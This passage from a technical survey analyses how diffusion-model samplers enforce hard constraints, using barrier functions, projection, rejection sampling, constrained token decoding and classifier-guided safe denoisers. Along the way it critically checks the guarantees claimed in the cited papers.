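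Adding up the remainders shows why such a bound matters. If the true margin at step $k$ falls short of the linear prediction by at most $R_k$, then

$$M_N \;\ge\; (1-\alpha\Delta)^N M_0 - \sum_k R_k.$$

The number of steps is proportional to $1/\Delta$, so for a deterministic sampler the sum is of order $\Delta$ and goes to zero as the steps get shorter. For a stochastic sampler the sum is of order 1, so shorter steps alone may not remove the violation.

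The direction of the error depends on the barrier. A flat boundary has a linear barrier, such as $x - 1$, and no error. If the excluded region is a ball and $b(x) = |x-z|^2 - R^2$, the true barrier is at least as high as the linear prediction. With a slack that shrinks linearly, the linear condition then implies the exact one, and the theorem covers the algorithm wherever it can find a correction. If the allowed set is a ball, the signs are reversed, so the curvature always makes the sample less safe than predicted.

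For example, suppose that one colour value, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, must match a reference to within a squared error of 0.005, so it may be off by up to 0.0707. With an initial slack of 1 and 200 steps, the tube allows an error of 0.1 just before the last step. Under the linear condition, a deterministic sample at that edge may end 0.075 from the reference. This violates the restriction, although the sample is outside $S$ by only about half a brightness level out of 255, which is too little to see.

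### Where the barrier has no slope

If the proposed step is unsafe and $\nabla b$ is zero, no correction satisfies the linear inequality. Gadginmath and colleagues assume that $\nabla b$ is non-zero on the boundary of $S$ and conclude that a correction always exists. But the tube is larger than $S$ until the end of the run, so the sample may need a correction far from that boundary, where the assumption does not apply.

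When the excluded region is a ball, the slope is zero at its centre. Very close to the centre, a correction exists but can be very large. Suppose the ball has radius 1, the sample is 0.001 from its centre, and the margin is 0.01 too small. The slope is then only 0.002, so the correction moves the sample by 5. The sample is now safely outside the ball but probably no longer realistic.

Allowed sets with several parts have the same problem between the parts. In one test, Gadginmath and colleagues required part of an image to match either of two pictures of windows. The natural barrier is the larger of the two individual barriers $b_A$ and $b_B$, which has a kink where they are equal, so they used a smooth substitute:

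$$b_\beta(x) = \frac1\beta \log\big(e^{\beta b_A(x)} + e^{\beta b_B(x)}\big).$$

Halfway between the two pictures, the gradients cancel. The actual correction steers each pixel towards a weighted average of the two references, which at that point is a blend that matches neither. By the connectedness argument, a continuous correction that can reach both windows must fail for some starting noise. In the test, the sampler settled on one window within the first few steps, and both windows appeared across several random starts. The substitute exceeds the true barrier by up to $\ln 2/\beta$, so a non-negative value does not guarantee a match.

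### A window in a bedroom

The main image test used a diffusion model that generates bedrooms at 256 by 256 pixels. A region of 50 by 70 pixels had to show a given picture of a window. Each of the 3,500 pixels had its own barrier,

$$b_p(x) = 0.005 - v_p\,|x_p - x_p^*|^2,$$

where $x_p$ contains the pixel's three colour values, $x_p^*$ those of the reference, and the weight $v_p$ falls from 1 to 0 near the edge of the region so that the window blends into the room. Because each barrier involves only one pixel, the sampler can compute the corrections separately.

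Gadginmath and colleagues compared four schedules for the slack, using 200 steps and 500 images for each. They report that every final image in all their experiments satisfied its constraints. By the $3/n$ rule, 500 images without a violation are compatible with a violation rate as high as 0.6%. The diversity column gives the Vendi score of the rest of the image, where a higher score means more variety. The score without corrections was 7.35.

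| Schedule | Slack left halfway through | Largest linearisation error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 7.42 | 6.62 |
| Mild exponential | 32% | 10.04 | 6.64 |
| Strong exponential | 18% | 5.81 | 6.66 |
| Cubic | 12.5% | 22.69 | 6.65 |

The corrected images kept about 90% of the diversity, and the corrections added roughly 13% to the computing time. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the window itself, since all 500 rooms have to suit the same window.

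The largest linearisation errors are more than 1,000 times the tolerance of 0.005. They must have occurred before the last step, since the final images satisfied the constraint. The cubic schedule tightens early and has even less slack left halfway through than the strong exponential schedule. Gadginmath and colleagues nonetheless attribute the cubic schedule's high error to late tightening, and recommend the strong exponential schedule because it tightens early. The errors in the table show no clear relation to when a schedule tightens, and each comes from a single run.

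The reported settings also show that the theorem did not apply to this test. Applying the exact condition at every step gives $M_N \ge (1-\alpha\Delta)^N M_0$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 200 steps of length 0.005 and an initial margin $M_0$ of at least 0.01, every constrained pixel would need a final barrier value $M_N$ of at least 0.0061. But the final value cannot exceed 0.005, even for a perfect match, so the exact condition must have failed at some step for every constrained pixel. The images could still satisfy the constraint, because the final value only has to be non-negative. The reported success rate is therefore evidence about the algorithm, but the theorem does not explain it. A larger $\alpha$ or a smaller initial margin could bring the required final value below the 0.005 limit.

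Another test switched the corrections off partway through a run. With corrections off for the last 5% of the run, the window looked the same as with corrections throughout. With them off for the last 30%, the window lost its fine lines, and with them off for the last 60%, it lost the view through the glass. When only the first 10% of the run had corrections, an unrelated headboard appeared instead of the window. Early corrections alone are therefore not enough to enforce the details of a pixel constraint. The test compared images by eye from one random start, so it does not show whether the image made without corrections for the last 5% was still within the tolerance.

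In a robotics test, the sampler planned movements for an arm that pushes a block, and the barrier limited how abruptly the movement could change. Over 100 episodes the corrected sampler never exceeded the limit, while the original exceeded it 14 times per episode on average. Both earned the same average reward, 0.92. The correction increased the time to compute each plan from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

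In all these tests, a formula defines the allowed set. For inappropriate content, Gadginmath and colleagues tried using neural classifiers and scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, as barriers. Several times the classifier rated unsafe images as safe with high confidence, which made the barrier positive, so the sampler made no correction.

### When the sampler works on a compressed code

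In a latent diffusion model, a certificate for the code $z$ may not hold for the image $D(z)$ that the decoder $D$ produces. For example, if the barrier requires the code to be close to a reference picture's code, the decoded image may still differ from the picture because compression loses detail and the decoder can magnify small differences.

One can instead apply the image barrier to the decoded image, using $b(D(z))$. Gadginmath and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose decoder turns a code of 16,384 numbers into an image with 786,432 colour values. They asked for a rustic bedroom with the reference window in one corner and computed the barrier's gradient through the decoder at every step. A distinct region appeared in the right place, but it was blurred, had the wrong colours and blended into its surroundings. They report no violation rate for this test.

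Gadginmath and colleagues blame the decoder, which is not invertible and introduces errors. But if the exact condition had held at every step, the final decoded image $D(z)$ would satisfy the constraint $b(D(z)) \ge 0$ whether or not the decoder is invertible. The condition must therefore have failed. One possible reason is that no code produces the required pixels. A window of 50 by 70 pixels has 10,500 colour values, while the corresponding part of the code has only about 220 numbers. Another possible reason is that the decoder is strongly curved, which makes the linear approximation less accurate. Gadginmath and colleagues suggest retraining the decoder for such constraints or correcting the pixels after decoding.

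### Barriers for robot plans

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, had already used barriers in diffusion models that plan a robot's movements. Their sampler takes an ordinary step, including its noise, and then replaces it with the nearest step that satisfies

$$\nabla b(x)\cdot u + \alpha(b(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $u$ is the velocity of the step and $\alpha$ is now an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. A plan that starts in $S$ cannot leave it in continuous time. For a plan that starts outside, the condition with a linear $\alpha$ makes the violation shrink exponentially, which brings it close to zero but never all the way.

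To close this gap, the proof assumes that near the boundary each step's noise has some probability $p$ of carrying the plan into $S$. With $j$ steps left, the probability of success is $1-(1-p)^j$, which Xiao and colleagues call "almost probability 1". For $p = 10\%$ and 20 steps, this probability is only 88%. Another version of their method avoids this argument by using a constraint that tightens over the run, like the later tube. Its theorem gives exact safety, but the proof relies on a result about smooth paths in continuous time, whereas the planner takes finite, noisy steps.

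In a maze with obstacles, plans from the original model had a worst barrier value of about $-0.98$. With the barrier condition, the worst values were around $-2\times10^{-7}$ and $-5\times10^{-7}$. These are about two and four times the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1, so rounding is a likely cause. Xiao and colleagues also suggest computation errors as the cause. Requiring $b \ge 10^{-6}$ instead of $b \ge 0$ should remove violations of this size.

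A plan can satisfy such a constraint and still be unusable. In *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, Yang, Lee and Han (2026) tested SafeDiffuser in a maze with random starts and goals. Its plans kept a small positive distance from the obstacle on average, but one example passes through it. A constraint on individual points of a plan allows this when two consecutive points lie on opposite sides of the obstacle. The existing methods in the comparison typically reached the goal without a collision in 40–50% of episodes. Yang and colleagues' method did so in 98%, by first choosing a safe route through states from the training data and then using diffusion only for the short stretches between those states.

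They also prove when a safety correction drives a plan away from the set of realistic movements. Let $d$ be the distance from that set, $F$ the part of the correction that points directly away from it, and $C$ the largest size of the learned score. If

$$d\,(F - C) > \tfrac12 A,$$

where $A$ limits the effect of noise and curvature, a sufficiently short step increases the expected squared distance. A sampler can thus satisfy a barrier condition at every step while its plans become physically impossible.

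### Solving for the final output

The tube restricts the noisy intermediate states, although only the output has to lie in $S$. The sampler of Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, leaves those states free. It is a deterministic sampler for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes an ordinary step and predicts the final output from the new state.
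2. It searches for the allowed output that best balances closeness to this prediction against a cost, such as the length of a robot's path.
3. It moves the intermediate state so that it is consistent with the chosen output.

In the last step, the chosen output is the final output, so it lies in $S$. This is Proposition 1, and it holds for finite steps and any learned velocity. It assumes that the search succeeds, but with a complicated non-convex set, a numerical solver may not find an allowed point even if one exists. Gadginmath and colleagues say this guarantee is subject to an approximation error, but Li and colleagues' error bounds concern how good the chosen output is, not whether it is allowed.

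HardFlow avoided every collision in 50 trials with a simulated robot arm. The best competing method, which projects the plan onto the allowed set in the later steps, was safe in 76% of trials, and the original model was safe in 6%. HardFlow also had no violations in 50 maze trials, where ordinary gradient guidance was safe in 88%.

The image test is closer to using a detector, because a neural network defines the constraint. Li and colleagues edited 200 photographs of faces with five instructions, such as "A photo of an old face", and required the perceptual difference from the original to stay below 0.06. All the edits made with their method met this limit, compared with none under gradient guidance and 93.9% under a relaxed form of projection. The proposition does not by itself guarantee this result, because the solver ran for a fixed number of iterations. The constraint was also easy to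 satisfy in principle, because the unedited photograph always meets it. A user who wants to exclude a kind of content may have no such allowed image available.

### A driving system and an exact check

BridgeGuard, the driving system of Qiu and colleagues, also corrects the plan at every step, but it does not enforce a condition on the result. It fits a curve with three coefficients to the predicted path, adjusts the coefficients to reduce a learned measure of collision, and passes the new path back to the planner. Their theorem covers an ideal continuous-time process, not this planner, and they say that the curves do not certify that a path is collision-free.

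The system checks for collisions only over the next half second. Besides the large improvement described earlier, Qiu and colleagues report that a stronger planner's success rate rose from 75.0% to 76.4%, a difference of about three routes on a benchmark of 220.

For a robot with known dynamics, an exact check can replace the linear approximation. In *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025), the planner simulates each proposed action and then a fallback manoeuvre from the resulting state. If the fallback stays safe and reaches a region where the robot can remain safe indefinitely, the planner accepts the action. Otherwise it switches to the fallback for the rest of the plan. The proof, like that of Theorem 4.2, is an induction over steps, but here the program verifies the condition at each step.

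This guarantee covers the planner as it is actually run, provided that the simulation is accurate, the robot starts in the safe region and has a suitable fallback manoeuvre, and nothing goes wrong between simulated time steps. The planner calculates its score from the robot's dynamics and a cost function instead of learning it from examples, so the method does not transfer directly to image generators.

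## Can projection or rejection guarantee what steering cannot?

A developer who needs a guarantee can also act on the finished output. Projection moves a forbidden output to the nearest allowed point, and rejection discards it and runs the sampler again. Either method keeps every released output in the allowed set $S$, whatever errors the sampler made, as long as the computer can perform the projection or the check exactly.

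### Moving an output to the nearest allowed point

The projection of an output $x$ onto $S$ is

$$P_S(x) = \arg\min_{y \in S} |y - x|.$$

If $S$ is closed, every sample has a nearest point in $S$, so projecting the sample onto $S$ guarantees that the output lies there. This guarantee does not depend on the score, the steering term or the step size. It also does not conflict with the connectedness argument, because the nearest point can jump from one part of $S$ to another.

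If the sampler's output distribution is already close to a good distribution $Q$ on $S$, a final projection does little harm. Projection leaves $Q$ unchanged, and applying the same map to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them, so the projected outputs are at least as close to $Q$ in that distance as the original ones. The Wasserstein distance to $Q$ can at most double, and it cannot grow if $S$ is convex. In the half-line example with exact steering and a noisy last step of 0.01, projection moves the 4% of outputs that violate the constraint by about 0.05 on average and leaves the rest unchanged. Without steering, projection would move most outputs to exactly 1, as in the single-step run described earlier, and remove most of the variety.

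Projection is easiest when the allowed set is convex, because each point then has exactly one nearest allowed point, and for simple shapes a formula gives it. Projection onto a disc moves an outside point straight to the edge, and projection onto a box clips each coordinate. A nonconvex set may have several nearest points, as it does for the centre of an excluded ball, and a numerical solver may stop at a point that is not the nearest or not even allowed. Jeon, Muehlebach and Tao (2026), in *Efficient Diffusion Models under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality Constraints via Landing*, call such projections "costly and often ill-defined" and replace them with a correction that takes less computation and needs no iterative solver.

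Projection is harder still for yes-or-no decisions. *Constrained Graph Diffusion for Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that projecting onto the exact set would mean solving a combinatorial problem at every step. The method instead projects onto a relaxed set, in which a decision can take any value between 0 and 1. A relaxed solution may contain a value such as 0.5, so this projection alone does not guarantee valid decisions.

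### Clipping and reflection

Many image generators already use projection when they clip pixel values at each sampling step to keep them between 0 and 255. Lou and Ermon (2023) point out in *Reflected Diffusion Models* that this creates a mismatch, because the network learned to reverse a noising process that had no clipping. They link the mismatch to artefacts such as oversaturated colours.

Reflected diffusion models build the boundary of $S$ into training. Noisy samples reflect off the boundary, so even the noisiest states lie inside $S$. The network learns the score of this process, and the sampler reflects in the same way. When $S$ is a cube, the sampler can fold any step that crosses a face back inside, so samples are guaranteed to stay in $S$ even with finite steps and an inaccurate score. On CIFAR-10, image quality was close to the best published results at the time. Nordenhög and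 Sharma (2025), in *Score-based constrained generative modeling via Langevin diffusions with boundary conditions*, developed a version that reflects the sample's velocity instead.

Reflection requires knowing the boundary before training starts. Lou and Ermon tested cubes and simplices (sets of non-negative numbers that add up to 1), which have simple formulas. *Integration Matters* (2026) observes that such methods are of little use when a developer can detect violations but cannot write down the constraint. Developers also cannot use them to add a new exclusion to a finished model.

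### Projection in a latent diffusion model

*Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (Zampini, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) corrects Stable Diffusion's compressed code during sampling. The method decodes the code, measures how far the image is from $S$, and uses the gradient through the decoder to adjust the code, repeating until that distance is below a tolerance. The result is generally not the nearest allowed code, because the nearest point in image space need not match the nearest point in code space. Projecting the decoded image and encoding it again is simpler, but it did not produce usable images.

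The theorem guarantees that the final output satisfies a convex constraint. The proof relies on one more projection, applied to the image itself after decoding. The earlier corrections bring the image close to $S$ so that this final projection changes it only slightly.

In the main test by Zampini and colleagues, the model generated pictures of a porous material in which exactly $K$ pixels had to be dark, meaning below zero on a scale from $-1$ to 1. This problem is not convex, although they call it convex. With two pixels and $K=1$, both $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are allowed, but their average $(0,0)$ has no dark pixel. The guarantee still holds because the projection is easy to compute. If there are too few dark pixels, the program sorts the others by value and moves those closest to zero just below it. With this projection, all images met the constraint exactly. When a text prompt specified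 the porosity instead, only 31.6% of images came within 10% of the target.

Another test required a material's response to compression to follow a given curve. Only an external simulator could calculate the response, and it provides no gradient, so the method estimated one from ten randomly perturbed designs. Five rounds took about two and a half minutes and reduced the mean squared error to 1.4, compared with 6.4 for the best earlier model. Zampini and colleagues say their guarantee also covers this test, but the procedure approximates the projection and stops at a tolerance, and they do not show that the set of suitable designs is convex.

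Some constraints have no formula, so a surrogate model, a network trained to recognise violations, has to be used instead. Zampini and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on two cartoon mice, Jerry and Mickey Mouse, and treated Mickey as protected. Corrections based on a classifier with just over 87% accuracy reduced the share of images showing Mickey from 33% to 10%, with little change in image quality. The researchers describe such constraints as satisfied only as far as the surrogate's accuracy permits. Even that claim is too strong for this test, because the corrections took place early in the run and nothing checked the finished image.

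### Projecting the prediction and adding noise again

Projecting during the run is difficult because the constraint may be meaningless for a noisy state, and projecting the predicted clean output directly can make it unrealistic. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) shows the second problem with simulated solutions of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic waves. The constraint fixes the sine of the solution at three of 128 points in time. Projecting to the nearest allowed solution changes only the values at those three points, which leaves sudden jumps before and after them.

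Their method describes $S$ by a function $c$ that is zero on $S$ and positive elsewhere. After each ordinary sampling step, it does the following:

1. It adjusts the noisy state until the network's clean prediction from that state has as small a value of $c$ as possible.
2. It takes this prediction and adds fresh noise to return it to the current noise level.
3. It repeats both operations several times before the next step.

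The results tend to stay realistic because the method changes the prediction only through the network. The fresh noise keeps the samples from collapsing onto a few nearest allowed points.

The theory concerns an ideal version that replaces the first operation with a random draw from all allowed clean outputs that could have produced the noisy state. If the state already has the distribution of noised allowed data, drawing this way and then adding fresh noise leaves that distribution unchanged. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe prove that repeating the ideal operation leads to this distribution from any starting state. The practical method uses a single prediction instead of a random draw, which introduces a bias that further repetitions do not remove. Its solver also stops after at most eight iterations, so its outputs are not guaranteed to be in the allowed set. The tests count an output as allowed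 if $c$ is below a small tolerance.

| Test | Allowed with Predict-Project-Renoise | Allowed with the next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Points on random curves in the plane | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Chaotic waves fixed at three moments | 82.7% | 8.2% |

The tolerances are strict; in the wave test, for example, an allowed solution may miss the prescribed sine values by only about 0.001 on average. A method that simply projects at every step was within tolerance in 1.4% of cases on the curves and 0.8% on the waves, probably because a curved constraint has no projection formula, so a solver has to approximate the projection. In the curve test, the distribution of its points also barely resembled the correct one.

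So about a fifth of the outputs still did not satisfy the constraints, which the paper's title describes as hard. The method requires a differentiable $c$, and Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe leave inequalities and discrete constraints to future work. An exclusion such as "no nudity" is an inequality on a detector's score, so these results provide little evidence of how the method would handle it.

### Generating until a check passes

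Rejection needs neither a gradient nor a nearest point. The program generates an output, checks whether it lies in $S$, and starts again if it does not. Let $\rho$ now be the share of the pretrained model's outputs that lie in $S$, and $p$ the density of those outputs. The accepted outputs have density

$$\frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}(x \in S)}{\rho},$$

which is exactly the pretrained model's conditional distribution. The ideal h-transform has the same target, but rejection reaches it with the finite-step sampler as it is, including all its errors.

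In rejection sampling, each attempt succeeds with probability $\rho$, so the expected number of attempts is $1/\rho$. If 2% of outputs are forbidden, this is $1/0.98$, or about 1.02, and fewer than one request in 100,000 needs more than three attempts. If only 0.1% are allowed, the expected number is 1,000, and it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of success. A real service has to stop at some point and must then return nothing, because returning a rejected output would break the guarantee. At that rate, with a limit of 1,000 attempts, 37% of requests would return nothing.

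The rate also varies from prompt to prompt. Forbidden images may make up 2% of a service's total output but nearly all of the images generated when a user asks for such content. Rejection sampling then reaches its attempt limit and the service refuses the request, which may be what the operator wants.

Guo and colleagues use the factor $1/\rho$ to argue for steering when the condition is rare. Their steered sampler needs only one run per sample once trained, but training also depends on successful unsteered runs. With $\rho = 0.1\%$, a million runs contain about 1,000 successes, which rejection would simply keep as finished samples. Learned steering is therefore worthwhile only if users want many more samples than the training runs produced, or if the network generalises well from few successes.

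Steering can also be combined with rejection. If a steered sampler violates the constraint with probability $v$, getting an accepted output takes $1/(1-v)$ attempts on average. In Guo and colleagues' waiting-time example, 9% of steered outputs and 63% of the original data violated the constraint, so steering reduces the expected number of attempts from 2.7 to 1.1. The accepted outputs all lie in $S$, though their proportions may differ from the correct conditional distribution. Steering saves more attempts when $S$ is thin, such as a curve in the plane. An unsteered sampler almost never lands within a strict tolerance of the curve, but Predict-Project-Renoise would need only about 1.3 attempts on average.

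When forbidden outputs are rare, checking each finished output and rejecting the forbidden ones is the guarantee that takes the least computing time. Steering that doubles the computing time of a run can't save time overall unless fewer than half the unsteered outputs are allowed. Steering is useful when allowed outputs are rare, and a final check can still provide the guarantee by rejecting the few violations that remain.

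Both methods guarantee only what the check measures. In the cartoon mouse test, suppose the classifier is wrong about 13% of the images of each mouse. Discarding every image it labels as Mickey would leave Mickey in about 7% of the accepted images, and each accepted image would take 1.6 attempts on average. Rejection would then be simpler than the correction Zampini and colleagues used, and slightly better than the 10% they achieved. Projection onto a set defined by a classifier carries a further risk, because it looks for the smallest change that gets an image past the classifier. Researchers use the same search to construct adversarial examples, inputs that fool a classifier while looking unchanged to a person. Rejection only filters what the model produces and doesn't search for the classifier's mistakes.

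### Forbidding single tokens in text

Diffusion models for text can rule out some outputs without any later correction. The most common kind starts with a sequence of masked positions and fills in a few at each step with tokens (words or pieces of words). For each masked position, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program can forbid a token there by setting its probability to zero and rescaling the others, so the sampler never chooses it, however wrong the network is. A step with Gaussian noise cannot rule out a region in this way.

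This works when each position has its own list of allowed tokens. The remaining difficulty is choosing among those tokens in the right proportions. Suppose one position allows "New" and "Los" and the next allows "York" and "Angeles". Choosing each token at random satisfies both lists but produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

In *Score Mismatch and Set-Constrained Sampling in Zero-Shot Conditional Discrete Diffusion*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) first choose the whole combination of tokens, with the probability that the pretrained model gives it. The sampler then holds these tokens fixed and fills in the rest. In tests on six topics, the resulting text had lower perplexity than text with randomly chosen combinations, meaning that another language model gave it a higher probability. For transport, perplexity fell from 101 to 61. The method took about 3% more time, but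 its formula adds up the probabilities of all allowed combinations, and there are already nearly ten million of these for ten positions with five options each.

Huang and colleagues also show that holding tokens fixed can distort the rest of the text. This does not happen in models that add noise by masking tokens, because a visible token in a partly masked text is always the original one. Other models add noise by replacing tokens with random ones. A visible token may then be a replacement, and treating it as original biases the other positions. Smaller steps do not remove this bias.

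### Constraints on the whole text

Rules applied to each position separately fail when validity depends on several tokens at once, because the sampler fills in several positions independently in the same step. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so each position may contain a point, but independent choices can produce the invalid "..". If the network gives each position an even chance of "1" or a point, the sampler produces ".." a quarter of the time.

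Their solution covers every rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton reads the text from left to right and keeps track only of which of a fixed number of states it is in, for example whether it has already seen a decimal point. The sampler works backwards from the end of the text to calculate the total probability of all valid endings from each position and state. It then draws a complete valid text, weighting each choice by these probabilities, much as the h-function weights the steps of a random walk. It keeps some of the tokens, masks the rest and repeats. The text just drawn is a valid completion of the kept tokens, so the next step always has at least one valid completion to draw, and the final text is valid by construction.

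On a test of calls to software functions, the method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, from 63.9% to 71.5% when it chose the most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it chose at random. Running time grew by less than 5%. All the calls had the right format, so the remaining errors were in their content. The method does not reproduce the model's exact conditional distribution, which Dang and Ermon call intractable.

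A finite automaton cannot fully check a programming language's syntax, because brackets can be nested to any depth. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) and *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) handle grammars with such nesting by proposing tokens and accepting them only if a valid completion still seems possible. Dang and Ermon object that these methods may reject so many proposals that they cannot guarantee a valid text within a fixed number of attempts.

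Other constraints concern totals, such as at least ten ocean-related words in a story or a minimum weight for a molecule. In *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, Tomasi, Moor and colleagues (2026) raise the probability of tokens that contribute to the total, and raise it further while the output is behind its target. This increased the share of stories with enough ocean words from 0.5% to 92.1%, and the share of sufficiently heavy molecules from 29.4% to 48.5%. Their theorem limits only the expected shortfall, so individual outputs can still fail. For applications that need strict guarantees, they suggest adding rejection or a final check. With guidance, rejection would take about 1.1 attempts per accepted story on average, instead of 200. Dang and Ermon's method could in principle guarantee the word count directly, since an automaton needs only eleven states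 to count from zero to ten.

Projection can also be applied to text. In *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025) change the token probabilities as little as possible to make the most probable text satisfy the constraint. They report no violations in any of their tests, including 1,000 continuations of toxic prompts, although perplexity rose from 47 to between 55 and 62. The theorem guarantees only approximate membership, and the same method succeeded in only 38% of cases in Tomasi and colleagues' story test. No automaton or formula defines toxicity, so the finding of no violations on the toxic prompts depends on how the surrogate model classified the text.

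## Can a sampler be steered away from a region known only from examples?

Rejection needs a test for whether an output is allowed, and barrier methods need a formula for the allowed set $S$. An operator who wants to exclude nudity or a particular painter's style often has neither, but may have someone who can label outputs, or a folder of pictures that the model should not imitate. In the ideal case, labels can be enough for exact steering, because a complete labelling rule defines $S$. A folder of pictures supports a guarantee only about the region near those pictures.

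### Steering by labels

Naderiparizi, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Don't be so negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance*, introduced an early method of this kind, called Gen-neG. It requires an oracle, a function that labels any finished output as allowed or forbidden. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a diffusion model on allowed data.
2. Generate outputs and let the oracle label them.
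3. Add noise to the labelled outputs and train a classifier to predict the label from the noisy version.
4. Guide the sampler with the classifier's gradient.
5. Treat the guided sampler as the new model and return to step 2.

The best possible classifier in step 3 is the h-function, so Naderiparizi and colleagues can prove that this classifier leaves no probability outside $S$. They also prove that it never makes allowed data less likely. A real classifier is imperfect, so some violations remain after the first round, and each new classifier learns from those the previous ones missed.

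Gen-neG keeps only the sampler's finished output and adds fresh noise to it, whereas Guo and colleagues keep the sampler's whole path. Gen-neG's approach uses fewer resources, but its classifier matches the sampler's own h-function only if the sampler's intermediate states have the same distribution as noised versions of its outputs.

### Why the ratio of allowed to forbidden examples matters

A good model produces few forbidden outputs, so a classifier trained on its raw output has few examples of them to learn from. Training on equal numbers of forbidden and allowed outputs would address this shortage, but it changes the steering term.

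Let $\alpha$ be the true share of allowed outputs, and let $r(x)$ be the density of noised allowed outputs at $x$ divided by that of noised forbidden ones. The correct classifier and its gradient are

$$C(x) = \frac{\alpha\, r(x)}{\alpha\, r(x) + 1 - \alpha}, \qquad \nabla \log C(x) = \big(1 - C(x)\big)\,\nabla \log r(x).$$

$\alpha$ affects the strength of the push but not its direction. Suppose 99% of outputs are allowed, and take a state where $r = 1$. The correct classifier gives 0.99, so the factor $1-C$ is 0.01. A classifier trained on equal numbers of allowed and forbidden examples gives 0.5, so the factor is also 0.5 and the push is 50 times too strong. Gen-neG trains on equal numbers but corrects the strength by weighting the loss on allowed examples by $\alpha$ and the loss on forbidden ones by $1-\alpha$.

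Too strong a push reduces violations but makes samples less realistic. On a checkerboard in the plane, one round without the weights reduced violations to about 0.03%, but it also emptied the allowed squares near their edges and made held-out data much less likely under the model. The main test used traffic scenes in which vehicles must not overlap or leave the road.

| Model | Scenes with a violation |
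|---|---|
| Original | 29.3% |
| One classifier, unweighted | 15.2% |
| One classifier, weighted | 17.2% |
| Several rounds, weighted | 12.2% |
| Several rounds, then merged into one network | 5.6% |

These classifiers learned from a separate label for each vehicle. With one label per scene, a single weighted classifier reached only 24.1%, presumably because such a label does not show which vehicle is at fault. The merging step trains a new network to imitate the guided score, so the sampler no longer has to run every classifier at each step. It also more than halved the violation rate, possibly because the new network learned from noised real scenes, all of which are allowed. In a test on human movement, where the body must not sink through the floor, one round reduced violations only from 18.9% to 15.4%.

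These rates are far from zero, but the oracle can also check finished outputs, so rejecting invalid ones can provide the guarantee. Naderiparizi and colleagues consider a self-driving car that cannot wait for a second attempt and must run several samplers in parallel. If each run fails with probability $v$, all $n$ runs fail with probability $v^n$. To keep the probability that all runs fail below one in a billion, the car needs 17 parallel runs at the original failure rate of 29.3%, or 8 at 5.6%.

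### Deriving the safe denoiser

Without an oracle, one can start from examples of what to avoid. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, divide the data into a safe and an unsafe part and correct the posterior mean. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the noisy state $x$ came from an unsafe image. The ordinary posterior mean $m$ is then a weighted mixture of the safe mean $m^S$ and the unsafe mean $m^U$:

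$$m(x) = \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,m^S(x) + \pi(x)\,m^U(x).$$

Solving for the safe mean gives

$$m^S(x) = m(x) + \beta^*(x)\,\big(m(x) - m^U(x)\big), \qquad \beta^*(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}.$$

The sampler uses $m^S$ in place of $m$. The correction points away from the average unsafe image, and its weight $\beta^*$ is the odds that the current state came from an unsafe image. In the ideal process, $1-\pi$ is the h-function, so the correction is the h-transform's exact steering term in another form.

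Suppose the clean data take three values. 0 and 4 are safe and have probability 45% each, and 3 is unsafe and has probability 10%. The calculation in the table covers two noisy states and leaves out the shrinking of the data.

| | State 2.5, noise 1 | State 2.9, noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it came from 3 | 35% | 99.97% |
| Ordinary mean $m$ | 3.34 | 3.0003 |
| Weight $\beta^*$ | 0.53 | about 3,300 |
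| Safe mean $m^S$ | 3.52 | 4.00 |

In the first case, a moderate weight moves the prediction slightly towards the safe value 4. In the second, the state almost certainly came from the unsafe value, and a huge weight magnifies a difference of 0.0003 into a move of 1. Overestimating $m^U$ by only 0.001 would change the corrected prediction from 4 to 0.72. A run would rarely reach such a state if the steering were exact, but it may when the steering is approximate.

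Multiplying $\beta^*$ by a constant has the same effect as changing the guidance strength. In a two-dimensional test by Kim and colleagues, half the correct weight left samples in the unsafe region. The correct weight removed them, and the remaining samples still covered the safe region. Double the correct weight also removed samples from safe areas around the unsafe region.

### What the approximations lose

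The theorem is an identity between three averages, and it holds for any division of the data into two parts. Exact confinement requires exact values for all three terms on the right-hand side. The pretrained network supplies an estimate of $m$, and Kim and colleagues approximate the rest from $N$ unsafe images $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$:

$$m^U(x) \approx \frac{\sum_n x^{(n)}\,q(x \mid x^{(n)})}{\sum_n q(x \mid x^{(n)})}, \qquad \beta^*(x) \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_n q(x \mid x^{(n)}),$$

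where $q(x \mid x^{(n)})$ is the density of $x$ if it came from image $n$. The true weight also requires the density of $x$ under all the safe data, which would mean going through billions of training images at every step. A constant $\eta$, tuned by hand, takes its place.

This removes the guarantee in several ways. In the image tests, a bell-shaped function of fixed width with a maximum of 1 replaces $q$, and $\eta$ is at most 0.33, so the weight never exceeds 0.33. The correct weight in the second column of the table is about 3,300, so a weight of 0.33 would move that prediction by 0.0001 instead of 1. The sampler also applies the correction only during roughly the first fifth of the run, because later corrections damaged the images. After that it runs unsteered and can still enter the unsafe region.

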